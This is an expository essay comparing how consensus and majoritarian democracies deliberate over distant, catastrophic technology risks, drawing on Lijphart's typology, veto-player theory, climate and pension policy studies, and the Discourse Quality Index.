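# How Consensus and Majoritarian Democracies Deliberate over Catastrophic Technology Risk

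## Two kinds of democracy and the problem of distant technical danger

Democracies differ in how widely they share power. A majoritarian democracy concentrates it in the party that wins an election, typically through a one-party cabinet and plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes in a district takes the seat. In a consensus democracy, power is spread more widely, typically through proportional elections, coalition cabinets and negotiation with organised interests. The standard account of this distinction is Arend Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* (2012), which compares thirty-six countries between 1945 and 2010. Both kinds of democracy have to deal with catastrophic technology risk, the chance that a technology causes very large or irreversible harm. Legislators usually have to judge this risk with little direct experience of such harm. Nuclear power and genetic engineering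 have raised the problem for decades, and advanced AI now does too.

Britain and Switzerland lie near opposite ends of Lijphart's range. Suppose a panel of scientists tells both governments that a new technology has a small chance, which nobody can quantify, of doing permanent damage decades from now. In Britain, one party normally holds every cabinet post and has a disciplined majority in the House of Commons. *The Westminster Model of Democracy* (Lijphart, 2012) explains that the cabinet therefore controls Parliament more than Parliament controls the cabinet. If the prime minister and a few colleagues take the warning seriously, Britain can have a law within the year, though the next government can repeal it by a simple majority. If they do not, the opposition can object and wait for the next election.

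In Switzerland, a scientific warning goes to the Federal Council, where four large parties divide the seven seats by a formula that dates from 1959. According to Lijphart (2012), in *The Consensus Model of Democracy*, parliament can vote down a government bill without forcing anyone in the government to resign, the two chambers have equal power over legislation, and strong national associations, especially business associations, regularly take part in policymaking. Far more people have to believe the scientists before the government acts than in a majoritarian democracy, and several of them can weaken the response. But when a law passes, most of the parties that could later repeal it have already supported it.

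### Ten variables on two dimensions

Lijphart begins by asking who should govern when the people disagree. The majoritarian answer is the majority, while the consensus answer is as many people as possible, with majority rule as a minimum. He deduces ten institutional differences from these two answers. Each difference is a scale, and a country can fall anywhere along it.

| Variable | Majoritarian end | Consensus end |
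|---|---|---|
| **Executives-parties dimension** | | |
| Cabinet | One party with a bare majority | Broad coalition |
| Executive and legislature | Executive dominates | Balance of power |
| Party system | Two parties | Many parties |
| Elections | Disproportional (plurality or majority) | Proportional representation |
| Interest groups | Many groups compete freely | A few large groups negotiate |
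| **Federal-unitary dimension** | | |
| Levels of government | Unitary and centralised | Federal and decentralised |
| Legislature | One chamber | Two equally strong, differently constituted chambers |
| Constitution | A simple majority can amend it | Only a special majority can amend it |
| Constitutionality of laws | Legislature has the last word | Courts review laws |
| Central bank | Depends on the executive | Independent |

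Although all ten variables follow from the same pair of principles, they fall into two groups. The executives-parties variables correlate with one another at an average strength of 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the federal-unitary variables at 0.47. Only one of the twenty-five correlations between the groups is statistically significant, so a country with coalition cabinets may as easily be unitary as federal.

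To explain the split, Lijphart borrows a distinction from the political theorist Robert Goodin. On the executives-parties dimension, people share power by meeting in a cabinet, in a legislative committee or with employers and unions. On the federal-unitary dimension, separate bodies each hold some power and may hardly meet. George Tsebelis similarly distinguishes two kinds of veto player, meaning a person, party or body that has to agree before policy can change. Partisan veto players are the parties inside a coalition, while institutional ones include second chambers and presidents. The distinction matters for expert warnings because a coalition partner can raise an objection while ministers are still drafting a bill and can drop it in exchange for something else, whereas a court can only strike down the finished law.

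### Where the countries stand

Lijphart's *Patterns of Democracy* maps thirty-six countries on both dimensions by their distance from the group's average. The table gives these positions in words.

| Country | Executives-parties | Federal-unitary |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Strongly majoritarian | Majoritarian |
| New Zealand before 1996 | Strongly majoritarian | More majoritarian than Britain |
| New Zealand since 1996 | Much closer to consensus | Little change |
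| United States | Moderately majoritarian | Very strongly consensual |
| Germany | Moderately consensual | Very strongly consensual |
| Switzerland | Strongly consensual | Strongly consensual |
| Netherlands | Strongly consensual | Near the middle |
| Denmark | Strongly consensual | Mildly majoritarian |
| Sweden | Consensual | Mildly majoritarian |

Few of these countries are pure cases. Switzerland comes closest to the consensus model, yet its supreme court cannot strike down federal laws. Denmark and Sweden have coalition or minority cabinets and strong interest associations, but both are unitary states that have abolished their second chambers. The Netherlands is unitary too, with two chambers and a constitution that is hard to amend. Even Britain has moved slightly away from the majoritarian model by giving Scotland and Wales their own assemblies and, in 1997, letting the Bank of England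 set interest rates.

The electoral system explains much of Britain's position. In 2005 Labour won 355 of 646 seats with 35.2 percent of the vote. Lijphart adopts the term "manufactured majorities" for such results, and every winning party in Britain from 1945 to 2005 depended on one.

New Zealand is the closest thing to an experiment. In 1978 the National party won 51 of 92 seats with 39.8 percent of the vote, although Labour had 40.4 percent, and in 1981 National won again with fewer votes than Labour. After returning to office, Labour appointed a Royal Commission on the Electoral System, which went well beyond its sponsors' wishes by recommending proportional representation. Both large parties opposed the change, but each promised a referendum at some point, and voters endorsed the new system in 1992 and again in 1993. The first election under it, in 1996, gave six parties seats but none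 a majority, so National had to form a coalition. In a lecture, Lijphart described New Zealand as the only former British colony that had faithfully followed the Westminster model on both dimensions. After 1996 it kept its single chamber and sovereign parliament, so the reform changed only the executives-parties dimension.

The United States combines features of both models. Its two adversarial parties, plurality elections and competing interest groups are majoritarian. But winning an election does not give a party control of the government as it does in Britain. A bill must pass both the House of Representatives and the Senate, the president can veto it, the courts can strike it down, and the states hold separate powers. Lijphart describes the president and Congress as roughly balanced in power, which is the main reason he places the country nearer the centre of the executives-parties dimension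 than Canada. On the federal-unitary dimension, only Germany is comparably close to the consensus end. This combination is awkward for dealing with a distant danger, because each party has an electoral reason to deny the other a success and neither can usually act alone.

### Corporatism and concertation

The interest-group variable is directly relevant to technology because firms build it and usually know the most about it. Under corporatism, a few large associations of employers, workers or other interests have a regular role in making policy. Concertation is the part of corporatism in which the government and these associations bargain before a bill reaches parliament. It works best where each sector has few groups, or one peak association that can speak for the rest. Under pluralism, the opposite arrangement, many competing groups lobby the government separately.

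Britain tried concertation once, in the 1975 Social Contract between the Labour government, the main union federation and the main employers' federation. It collapsed within two years, when the unions refused further wage restraint and the government imposed wage ceilings. Concertation has lasted in Switzerland, in a form the political scientist Peter Katzenstein calls liberal corporatism. Business associations are stronger than unions in this form, while unions predominate in what he calls social corporatism.

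This difference could matter more for technology policy than whether a country has corporatism at all. Corporatist bodies developed to deal with wages and prices. Where employers predominate, an industry that wants to build a risky technology may be represented while the people exposed to the risk are not, unless they belong to a union or a party that takes up their case.

### Why these dangers are hard for any democracy

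Elections work as a check because voters can see what a government did and punish it. That check fails when the harm from a dangerous technology appears only after the ministers who permitted it have retired. Ministers who fund precautions will likewise never get credit for them. Such a precaution is a policy investment, meaning a policy that imposes burdens now for benefits that arrive much later. The burdens fall on current voters and on firms that can say how much they would lose. Many of the beneficiaries cannot vote yet because they are too young or have not been born.

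Lijphart quotes the economist Sir Arthur Lewis, for whom democracy means first of all that "all who are affected by a decision should have the chance to participate". The coalitions typical of consensus democracy include more living people in decisions than a one-party cabinet does, but they exclude future generations just as completely.

The probability of a catastrophe is also hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate how often a familiar component fails from past failures. For an event that has never happened, they rely on models and judgement, and qualified people's estimates may differ by a factor of a thousand. If a government acts and nothing goes wrong, nobody can show whether the precaution worked or the danger was never there. Legislators cannot settle such disputes themselves, so they depend on experts, many of whom work for the industry concerned or hope to.

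Irreversibility undermines the usual democratic remedy for mistakes, which is to vote the government out and try something else. Majoritarian systems are especially good at that remedy because a new government can repeal nearly any law its predecessor passed, but repealing a law cannot recall an organism that has spread in the wild. Easy repeal also works against precautions, which have to survive every change of government for as long as the danger lasts. However, Manfred Schmidt, one of the critics surveyed in Bernauer and Vatter's *Power concentration and power diffusion*, points out that majoritarian systems can change policy faster in a sudden crisis, and a distant danger may become one if governments ignore the early warnings. Whether coalitions are better at keeping to a long-term course is an empirical question.

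Democracies sometimes shield long-term tasks from electoral pressure, most familiarly by making the central bank independent. John Goodman has argued that politicians give up control of the bank when they expect to lose office soon and want to limit what their successors can do. If he is right, countries with dominant, durable cabinets should have less independent central banks. Lijphart tested this in thirty-six countries and found practically no relation (a correlation of −0.06), so at least on this measure, weaker executives were no more willing to give up control.

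### Objections to the typology

Steffen Ganghof rejects the basic contrast because, as Bernauer and Vatter report, he considers both of Lijphart's models majoritarian. He has a point, since a coalition cabinet also passes its bills by majority vote, and parties outside the coalition lose those votes just as the British opposition does. The models differ in how the majority forms and how many parties it contains. Ganghof also objects that Lijphart mixes rules with behaviour. An electoral law is a rule, whereas politicians decide the number of parties in a cabinet after each election. It is therefore safer to record rules and behaviour separately and to ask in each case which of them slowed, changed or stopped a decision.

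Taagepera also argues, in *Arend Lijphart's Dimensions of Democracy*, that most of the executives-parties indicators are outputs. Electoral rules shape the party system, which shapes the cabinet, and a country cannot get four parties simply by writing that number into its constitution. The federal-unitary features, however, can mostly be designed deliberately. A legislature that wanted better oversight of a technology could not legislate a habit of compromise, but it could create an independent regulator by statute.

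The statistics are also open to doubt. Lijphart used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many related measures. His version forces the dimensions to be unrelated, so their independence is partly built in, though the weak correlations between the two groups of variables support it separately. Susumu Shikano resampled the countries many times (bootstrapping) and concluded that the data were not robust enough to yield two dimensions. Bernauer and Vatter prefer four dimensions: proportional, decentral, presidential and direct power-sharing, which covers referendums and popular initiatives. Using data up to 2022, they find that the proportional pattern is largely stable and that countries have converged slightly towards more power-sharing. The country positions above are long-run averages, and the gaps between countries may have narrowed since. Comparing single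 features, such as a coalition partner's veto or a seat for industry on an advisory council, does not require the totals or depend on how many dimensions there are.

Rudy Andeweg's *Lijphart versus Lijphart* (2001) raises the objection most relevant to technical danger. In 1968 Lijphart had warned that cooperation among party leaders in a society without deep divisions would leave voters no real choice and push them towards parties hostile to the whole system. By 1999 he was recommending consensus democracy to homogeneous countries too. Andeweg sides with the earlier Lijphart. He argues that a country divided mainly by religion or language needs to include all the groups, but one divided mainly between the political elite and everyone else needs competition, because an opposition has a selfish interest in watching the rulers and telling voters what it finds.

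Andeweg's evidence is thin. It consists of a table of twelve European countries, in which the populist right averaged 22.0 percent of the vote in Austria and 20.9 percent in Italy during the 1990s, and nothing in Britain. Majoritarian France, at 14.2 percent, and the consensual Netherlands, at 1.8 percent, did not fit the pattern, although the Dutch exception ended in 2002, when Pim Fortuyn's party took 17 percent. Lijphart replied that proportional representation simply lets small parties win seats, and that majoritarian elections often fail to remove governments that voters dislike.

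Andeweg's reasoning about monitoring is more convincing than his table. He thinks competition matters most when officials, firms and their scientific advisers are in conflict with a public that has to take their word, as tends to happen in disputes over hazardous technology. If all the large parties have jointly approved a reactor programme, none of them gains by publicising a report that it is unsafe. In a consensus system, that is left to someone outside the agreement, perhaps a small party, a court or a panel of citizens, so the outsider's access to the report matters a great deal.

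## How electoral rules, industry bargaining and veto points shape long-term policy

Elected governments sometimes make policy investments. In *Governing for the Long Term*, Jacobs (2011) studies the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States and identifies three conditions under which they do so. First, politicians need some electoral safety, or voters will punish them for the short-term cost. Second, they must expect the long-term benefit to arrive. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, describes this as general agreement among political leaders that the policy will pay off and is unlikely to fail. Third, the government must be able to overcome opposition from the organised groups that would bear the cost.

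Electoral safety alone does not lead governments to invest for the long term. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs 2008) compares pension reforms in Britain and the United States, which both faced rising costs as their populations aged. Margaret Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and a divided opposition, yet her 1986 reform imposed hardly any short-term cost. It cut the pensions of future retirees, and the cuts to the earnings-related scheme were to take full effect only in 2010. The US Congress, by contrast, passed tax increases that began almost at once. Its 1977 law cost contributors more than 0.4 percent of GDP a year at first. A second law in 1983 took over half a percent, and projections at the time showed it would keep the system solvent until 2060.

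Jacobs explains the difference through interest groups, which follow distant consequences more closely than most voters do. An employers' federation that expects a large pension bill in thirty years might accept higher contributions now to avoid it, but it would prefer to shift the bill to someone else, which Jacobs calls delayed redistribution. In Britain, groups allied with the governing party could do this because the losers could not stop them. In the United States, the losers had allies in Congress who could block it, so paying early became the best option left. Jacobs argues that dispersed power can encourage investment if politicians also have some protection from voters, and expects no reform without that protection.

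His argument assumes that the potential losers are organised. Unions and lobbies defended future pensioners in Washington, but future generations have neither. A group can therefore shift a technology's dangers onto them under either system.

### What a lost vote costs a government

Finnegan (2019), in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking*, applies Jacobs's conditions to climate policy and asks which institutions help meet them. He concludes that proportional elections provide electoral safety and that concertation helps governments overcome organised opposition. The version published in *Comparative Political Studies* (Finnegan 2022) has the same argument and main conclusion, but all of his figures cited below come from the 2019 working paper.

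Finnegan assumes that voters dislike paying now for later benefits. Proportional electoral rules protect a government from their anger because a party that loses a few votes loses only a few seats, and because voters find it harder to decide which member of a coalition to blame.

A hypothetical election shows the first effect. Party A governs in a 100-seat legislature, with Party C's support if needed. Party A raises fuel taxes, and at the next election 4% of voters in every district switch from Party A to Party B.

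| Party | Vote share, percent | Seats, proportional rules | Seats, plurality rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 42, then 38 | 42, then 38 | 56, then 42 |
| B | 38, then 42 | 38, then 42 | 38, then 52 |
| C | 14 | 14 | 4 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 2 |

The plurality column assumes that A held fourteen of its districts by fewer than eight points over B. Each switching voter takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so a four-point switch closes an eight-point gap. For each point of the vote it loses, A loses one seat under proportional rules and three and a half under plurality rules. Political scientists call this ratio the seats-votes elasticity. The proportional coalition of A and C falls from 56 seats to 52 and can stay in office, whereas the plurality government loses office.

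The result depends on how many districts are close. If A had won all of its districts by ten points, it would have lost no seats to the same swing, which is why a plurality government with a divided opposition can be very safe. Proportional rules don't guarantee safety either, since a coalition that began with 53 seats would have lost its majority.

### Buying the consent of industry

A government that voters are unlikely to remove still has to decide whether to compensate or ignore the firms its policy would hurt. Finnegan lists four drawbacks of compensation, adapted from the political scientist Johannes Lindvall: exemptions weaken the policy, payments need administrators, negotiations take time, and voters may resent the deal.

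Concertation makes each of these problems easier to manage. The associations can commit their members to a deal. They usually know the minister from earlier bargains and talk in private, which limits the public reaction. They can also work through existing offices and procedures. Industry agrees to support the government's policy, or at least not to campaign against it, and in return gets influence over how much it pays and how quickly.

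The first deal is likely to be generous to polluters. Finnegan expects the policy to become stricter later, because the parties and associations that agreed to it have little reason to abandon it and can negotiate further increases. In Sweden, his example, industry paid a much lower carbon tax rate than households for years, until the government equalised the rates in 2018.

Proportional elections make this bargain easier to strike. If ministers can risk charging households more, they can exempt some firms without weakening the policy overall. Finnegan therefore expects proportional elections and industry bargaining to work better together than either does alone.

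He expects a different sequence in a majoritarian democracy with competing interest groups. Ministers are afraid to raise household prices, so they put the cost on industry, and no association can make a deal for industry as a whole. When the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on power-plant emissions under the Clean Power Plan, it received 1,762 comments from companies and organisations, and neither the utilities nor the industry associations agreed among themselves. Firms that have no part in designing a policy tend to fight it in public or in court, then wait for a friendlier government. Australia introduced a carbon price in 2011 and repealed it three years later, after a change of government.

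### A test with carbon prices

To test the argument, Finnegan needed to compare climate policies that take many forms, including taxes, subsidies and regulations. He used estimates by Althammer and Hille of what an extra unit of carbon-based energy effectively costs its users, known as its shadow price. The calculation is

Z = p + λ

where Z is the shadow price, p is the world market price without government intervention, and λ is the difference that policy makes. A positive λ means that policy makes carbon-based energy dearer, and a negative one means that it subsidises its use.

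Finnegan's data cover eighteen countries and 33 economic sectors between 1995 and 2009. Denmark had the highest average λ, at $655 per tonne of oil equivalent (a standard unit of energy). France averaged $13, and Australia, Canada and the United States had negative averages.

Finnegan then compared λ with concertation, scored 0, 1 or 2 by how routinely employers and unions take part in policymaking. His regressions separate differences between countries from changes within a country over time. They control for EU membership, veto points, how green the governing parties are, fossil fuel production and economic growth. Each coefficient in the table is the change in λ associated with a one-point increase in concertation.

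| Who pays | Between countries | Within a country |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.141 | 0.046 |
| Consumers | 0.264 | 0.074 |
| Producers | 0.025 (not significant) | 0.020 (not significant) |
| Consumers minus producers | 0.238 | 0.054 |

If the units are thousands of dollars, as they appear to be, one step up the scale is associated with about $141 more per tonne of oil equivalent across the economy. Consumers pay nearly all of it. In Denmark, they paid on average about $1,000 more than producers for each unit of carbon-based energy.

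Electoral rules are harder to test because they rarely change. Across the eighteen countries, those with more proportional results had a higher λ. A further regression tests whether concertation has a larger effect where elections are proportional. It estimates the effect of a one-step increase in concertation as 0.0847 minus 0.00766 times the country's score for electoral disproportionality, where zero means that seats match votes exactly. The effect is about 0.07 at a score of 2 and almost zero at a score of 11. This fits the theory, although the interaction is statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level.

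The evidence has other weaknesses. Concertation changed in only nine of the eighteen countries, so the within-country results come from half the sample. The measure λ also includes every policy that alters energy prices, whatever its purpose. It counts a fuel tax meant to raise revenue as climate policy, but not a voluntary agreement by steelmakers to cut emissions. The data show that governments which negotiate with industry make carbon-based energy more expensive, but they are weaker evidence that those governments act out of concern for the distant future.

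### Polluters at the table

Matto Mildenberger takes a much less favourable view of bargaining with industry in *Carbon Captured*, which examines Norway, the United States and Australia. He argues that polluters often enjoy "double representation", with industrial unions that fear job losses speaking for them on the left and business associations that oppose the costs speaking for them on the right. Whichever side wins an election, somebody in government will defend carbon-intensive industry. Corporatism strengthens polluters' position because it gives both groups a role in designing policy. In his account, Norway systematically shielded its politically connected industrial polluters.

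Finnegan replies that Mildenberger looks only at the cost to producers. A policy that exempts a smelter but doubles the tax on petrol may still be strict overall. He adds that average costs for industry were also higher in the negotiating countries than in the competitive ones. But after controlling for other differences between countries, he finds no significant link between concertation and what producers pay. The 2019 results therefore do not refute Mildenberger on the narrower question of whether corporatism makes industry itself pay.

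Norway shows that a state can tax an industry every year and still rescue it when its survival is in doubt. In *Escaping the Carbon Curse*, Lemphers calls Norway an early innovator that has steadily added climate policies, including a carbon tax on its oil and gas industry. In *A Window of Adversity*, Bang, Hovi and colleagues use Mildenberger's theory to explain why Norway gave that industry exceptionally generous support during the Covid-19 crisis.

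Campos, Ginefra and colleagues (2026), in *Institutions and Climate Change*, review the wider research and find many cases that support Mildenberger. They report a cross-national study by Klagges in which corporatist countries priced carbon less heavily, the opposite of Finnegan's result. In Austria, employers' and workers' organisations kept ambitious climate proposals from reaching parliament. German unions negotiated €40 billion and a 2038 deadline for closing the coal industry. Britain, by contrast, phased out coal quickly after 2015 because the industry had no institutional channel to block the change.

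*The Institutional Sources of Economic Transformation* partly reconciles these findings. It compares how governments responded to a shared shock, the 1973 oil crisis, and separates policies that charge consumers from those that charge producers. Proportional elections and strong welfare states helped governments charge consumers, while corporatism and an autonomous bureaucracy helped them charge producers. This result is more favourable to corporatism than Finnegan's producer figures are. The autonomous bureaucracy may explain the difference, since officials who do not depend on an industry can bargain with it from a stronger position.

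Older research on the environment also suggests that the parts of consensus democracy have different effects. In *Institutions and Environmental Performance in Seventeen Western Democracies*, Scruggs (1999) examined environmental outcomes from the early 1970s onwards. Countries with corporatist arrangements did much better than pluralist ones, even after he allowed for income and the importance of manufacturing. Other consensual features of a country's politics explained little. If Scruggs is right, organised bargaining with employers and unions improves environmental outcomes more than having several parties in the cabinet does.

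How consensus democracies perform also depends on the kind of environmental policy. In twenty-three rich democracies in the 1990s, countries nearer the consensus end of the executives-parties dimension did more about everyday matters such as recycling, waste water and unleaded petrol (a coefficient of 0.40), but less to protect endangered species and strict nature reserves (−0.365). A plausible reason is that recycling bothers few organised interests, whereas habitat protection restricts farmers and foresters, who can use their influence in a consensus system to block it. The federal-unitary dimension was positively related to both kinds of policy (0.353 and 0.153). Neither dimension was significantly related to environmental taxes, which fits poorly with Finnegan's findings, although taxes were measured as a share of government revenue and not as a price.

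The same data showed no institutional effect on nuclear energy. This is the only one of these results that concerns a hazardous technology, but the measure was the share of a country's energy that came from reactors, which doesn't show how strict the country's safety rules were.

### Why the same veto can block a law and protect it

George Tsebelis's theory of veto players explains part of this mixed record. Every veto player has to agree to a policy change, so adding another can only reduce the number of possible changes or leave it the same. Players who want very different things reduce it most. Repeal requires the same agreement, so the players who make a law hard to pass also make it hard to remove.

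Suppose legislators can set the strictness of a technology's safety rules from 0, meaning no rules, to 10, meaning a ban. One party prefers 6 and another prefers 2. If each governs alone in turn, the rules move between 6 and 2. If they govern together and start with no rules, the second party will reject anything above 4, because it would rather have no rules. They might settle on 3. After that, each party will block the other's changes, since the first wants stricter rules and the second wants looser ones. If a third party that prefers 1 joins before the negotiations begin, nothing stricter than 2 can pass.

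Renewable energy policy in Britain and Germany roughly followed this pattern. Campos and colleagues describe a comparison of the two countries by the political scientist Matthew Lockwood. The German government kept supporting renewables even though this cost consumers about €7 billion a year, while British ministers reversed subsidies that cost around £1 billion after hostile press coverage and a rebellion by their own backbenchers. When Germany's governing coalition tried to cut its guaranteed prices for renewable electricity in 2012, the upper house blocked the cut because several states by then had jobs in the industry to protect. The upper house could also have blocked the original law if coal regions had controlled the chamber.

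Veto players protect whatever is already in place, so they can block new long-term policies or preserve existing ones. There is cross-national evidence of both effects. Campos and colleagues report that Madden found fewer climate policies in rich countries with more veto points. They also describe research by Finnegan and others on fuel taxes after the oil shocks of the 1970s. Countries with proportional elections and strong welfare states kept their taxes high, while majoritarian countries let them fall by 20 to 40 percent in real terms over the next decade, but the advantage disappeared where unions opposed the taxes. It therefore matters a great deal whether safety rules are adopted before the industry is established.

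Jacobs's pension cases qualify veto-player theory, which works best when a reform has outright losers. A group that pays for an investment now may also benefit from it later, which gives it a reason not to veto the investment. A chemical manufacturer might accept expensive safety equipment if it expects to be operating the same plant in thirty years and fears that one accident would end its business, whereas a start-up that expects to be sold in three years has much less to gain from the equipment.

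### The case for concentrated power

Supporters of majoritarian democracy rightly point out that addressing a distant danger sometimes requires a government to act against the wishes of a powerful industry, and that a single party with a majority can do so. Lijphart accepts that concentrated power can produce decisive leadership and coherent, rapid policy, but he replies that fast decisions are not necessarily wise. The same is true of slow decisions, and delay is itself dangerous when firms are already building the technology.

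Responsibility is also clearer in majoritarian systems, where voters know which party relaxed the safety rules, provided they learn about it in time. Finnegan treats the difficulty of blaming a coalition as an advantage because it lets ministers impose costs, but it also lets them ignore a danger without anyone knowing whom to punish. Jacobs makes a related point that electoral safety gives politicians room to act but doesn't determine how they use it.

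A majoritarian government may still be able to make some policies last. Between 2006 and 2008 the main British parties competed to support action on climate change, and the Labour government used the opportunity to pass the Climate Change Act, which requires governments to set targets twelve years ahead. Finnegan thinks politicians adopt such targets to limit what their successors can do, which is also why Goodman thought they adopted independent central banks. However, the Act did not prevent constant changes to British renewable energy and carbon pricing policy.

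Lindvall has given the most developed reply to the majoritarian case. *Power Sharing and Reform Capacity* (Lindvall 2010) argues that a country's ability to adopt beneficial reforms depends more on whether its veto players can make credible promises to each other than on how many there are. His later book, *Reform Capacity*, says a government can overcome opposition either by concentrating power and ignoring the losers or by sharing power and compensating them. If compensation works, a country with many veto players can still make large changes. Lindvall thinks such a country has a particular advantage when a reform has short-term costs and long-term benefits.

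Compensating the losers from a reform often fails, though. The book chapter *How Reforms Fail* notes that a promise of compensation is worthless if the losers believe that the winners will break it. Compensation can also create problems of its own. SNS's *Six obstacles for political reforms* (2021) describes how many European governments responded to unemployment in the 1970s and 1980s by encouraging early retirement, which proved so expensive that they later had to change the policy. Package deals are also harder when different levels of government control the things the parties want to trade. In federal countries such as Germany, a national minister may be unable to offer what a state government wants. Campos and colleagues add that an industry which expects compensation has a reason to threaten more opposition than it intends.

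Andersson and Lindvall (2018) accept part of the majoritarian argument. In their game-theoretic model, governments often manage crises better when one party holds power, but are more likely to invest when several parties share it. Both kinds of failure occur because politicians cannot commit to future policy. A single-party government may refuse to pay for a forty-year programme that its opponents could cancel within four years. In a crisis, a coalition party may refuse to make a concession because it doubts that its partners will reciprocate later.

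The trade-off between speed and durability is therefore less strict than a count of veto players implies. A coalition can act quickly if it can make a credible offer to those who lose from the policy, and a single-party government can make lasting policy if the opposition agrees with it. Neither condition is common where a technology has made a few firms very rich and the parties disagree about whether it is dangerous.

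### From climate change to rare catastrophes

Most of this evidence concerns pensions and carbon, which resemble catastrophic technology risk in some respects. *The Enduring Credibility Challenge of Long-Term Global Environmental Policy* (Sprinz and Tørstad, 2026) defines a long-term policy challenge as one that lasts at least a generation, involves deep uncertainty and has the character of a public good. Storing radioactive waste easily meets that definition. So does the risk that an engineered organism spreads in the wild, since nobody can keep the benefit of preventing it to themselves.

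However, the costs fall on different people. Climate policy can work by charging millions of households, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it. Finnegan's central result depends on this, because governments exempted industry and made consumers pay instead. Taxing the people who use a reactor's electricity does not make the reactor safer, so the operator has to install the equipment or stop running the plant. A carbon tax is still useful if it exempts the largest steelworks, but a safety rule that exempts the largest developer of a dangerous technology may leave most of the danger in place. Finnegan's findings are weakest on this point, and Mildenberger's warning about insiders is most relevant.

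Governments could still compensate producers in other ways, such as paying for safety research, sharing the cost of insurance or allowing more time to comply. These measures would keep the safety rule while reducing producers' losses from it. They might not satisfy producers, however, especially if delay allows a competitor to get ahead.

Each reduction in emissions lowers future warming a little, so a weak carbon tax that lasts may do more good than a strong one that the next government repeals. Precautions against a single irreversible event, however, may work only if they are strict enough. In the earlier example, the coalition kept the rules permanently at 3, while the alternating governments moved between 6 and 2. If preventing a disaster requires rules of at least 2.5, the coalition's country is always protected and the other is exposed half the time, but if it requires 5, the coalition's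 country is never protected. The case for durable compromise therefore depends on whether the compromise is strict enough, and comparing electoral systems cannot establish that.

Evidence about policy stability in one field may not transfer to another either. A sudden shock can change the positions of all the veto players at once. Germany has coalition governments and many veto players, yet it extended the lives of its reactors in 2010 and decided in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, to close them. A policy adopted without veto players' approval also has little protection. In the United States, a president can revoke a predecessor's executive orders alone, and the new president revoked the main federal order on AI in 2025.

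The largest gap concerns Jacobs's second condition, that politicians expect the benefit to arrive. Finnegan concentrates on electoral safety and organised opposition, and the governments in his sample had all signed a treaty recognising climate change as a problem by the years he studied. With a rare catastrophe, the parties may disagree about whether the danger exists. Proportional elections can protect a minister who acts on a warning, and concertation can provide a way to compensate firms that lose out, but someone must first persuade the minister and enough other legislators that the warning is sound.

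## How legislators argue in chambers, commissions and advisory councils

How legislators argue with one another partly determines whether a scientific warning persuades them. The political scientists Jürg Steiner, André Bächtiger, Markus Spörndli and Marco Steenbergen developed the Discourse Quality Index to measure the quality of such debate. They based it on the work of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect accepts its consequences after an open exchange of reasons. A debate scores well when speakers justify their demands, consider the common good and take their opponents' arguments seriously.

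### How coders score a speech

*Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) sets out the procedure. Coders divide a transcript into speeches, counting each interruption as a separate speech. They keep only the passages that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the legislature should or should not decide, and score each speech on seven indicators.

| Indicator | Lowest score | Highest score |
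|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: others disrupt the speaker | 1: the speaker can take part normally |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason | 3: at least two complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: the interests of particular groups | 2: the common good |
| Respect for groups | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for demands | 0: only negative statements | 2: at least one positive statement |
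| Respect for counterarguments | 0: the speaker ignores them | 3: the speaker explicitly values them |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker holds to a position | 2: the speaker offers a compromise on the matter at hand |

Their worked example is a five-hour House of Commons debate on women's issues in February 1998. David Rendel, a Liberal Democrat, said that taxing men and women separately would give abused women the courage to leave home. He scored 2 for justification because he named a policy, a benefit and the link between them. Jacqui Lait, a Conservative, suggested that parents who did not need receipts could spend a childcare allowance on washing machines. She scored 1 because she offered no evidence that they would. Earlier, Lait had raised a problem with pension funding. The minister, Harriet Harman, called it an important issue and scored 3 for respecting a counterargument.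 All 56 speeches scored 0 for constructive politics because nobody moved from their initial position.

Steiner and Steenbergen coded the debate separately and agreed on 91.5 percent of 504 judgements. That figure slightly overstates the coding's reliability, because it includes indicators on which every speech received the same score. Although both had helped design the index, they agreed only 73 percent of the time on the level of justification.

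The index leaves out sincerity, which Habermas considered essential, because coders cannot tell from a transcript whether speakers mean what they say. It also does not measure accuracy, so a legislator who gives two complete but false reasons for trusting a reactor design gets the top score for justification. This is a serious gap in debates about technical dangers, and a high score is best read as a sign that legislators were willing to listen to evidence.

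### Debates in four countries

The team applied the index to 52 debates in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. In *Deliberative Demokratie zwischen Faktizität und Geltung*, Bächtiger and Tschentscher (2007) explain why they expected coalition rule to help. When every large party is in the government, the government has a lot to lose by ignoring one party's objections. Voters also find it hard to credit a success to a single party, so electoral competition matters less. In Britain, when the opposition helps to improve a bill, the government usually takes the credit. Members who privately agree with the other side still have to say in public that its proposal is useless.

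The table summarises the results. "Higher" and "lower" mean that the difference was statistically significant.

| Feature | Quality of reasons | Respect for opposing positions | Agreement with counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule by all large parties (Switzerland) | Higher than in Germany only | Higher | Higher |
| Second chamber | No effect | Higher | Marginally higher |
| Closed doors | Lower | Higher | No effect |
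| Less polarised issue | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Veto power | No effect | Higher in some models | No effect |
| Presidential system | Lower | Higher in some models | No effect |

Legislators treat each other with more respect in closed meetings, but they give weaker reasons and appeal less often to the common good. In Jon Elster's study of three constitutional assemblies, including Philadelphia in 1787 and Paris from 1789 to 1791, delegates likewise spoke more seriously and respectfully in private but also bargained more. A private committee may therefore be the easiest place for a legislator to admit that a favoured technology is dangerous, but an industry's allies can also most easily get by with a poor argument there.

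Requiring everyone's consent does not reliably improve the discussion either. The game theorists David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen argue that a unanimity rule encourages supporters of the status quo to share what they know but gives everyone else a reason to withhold information. Supporters of vetoes reply that members who cannot be outvoted have to be persuaded. The weak results for veto power don't settle the dispute.

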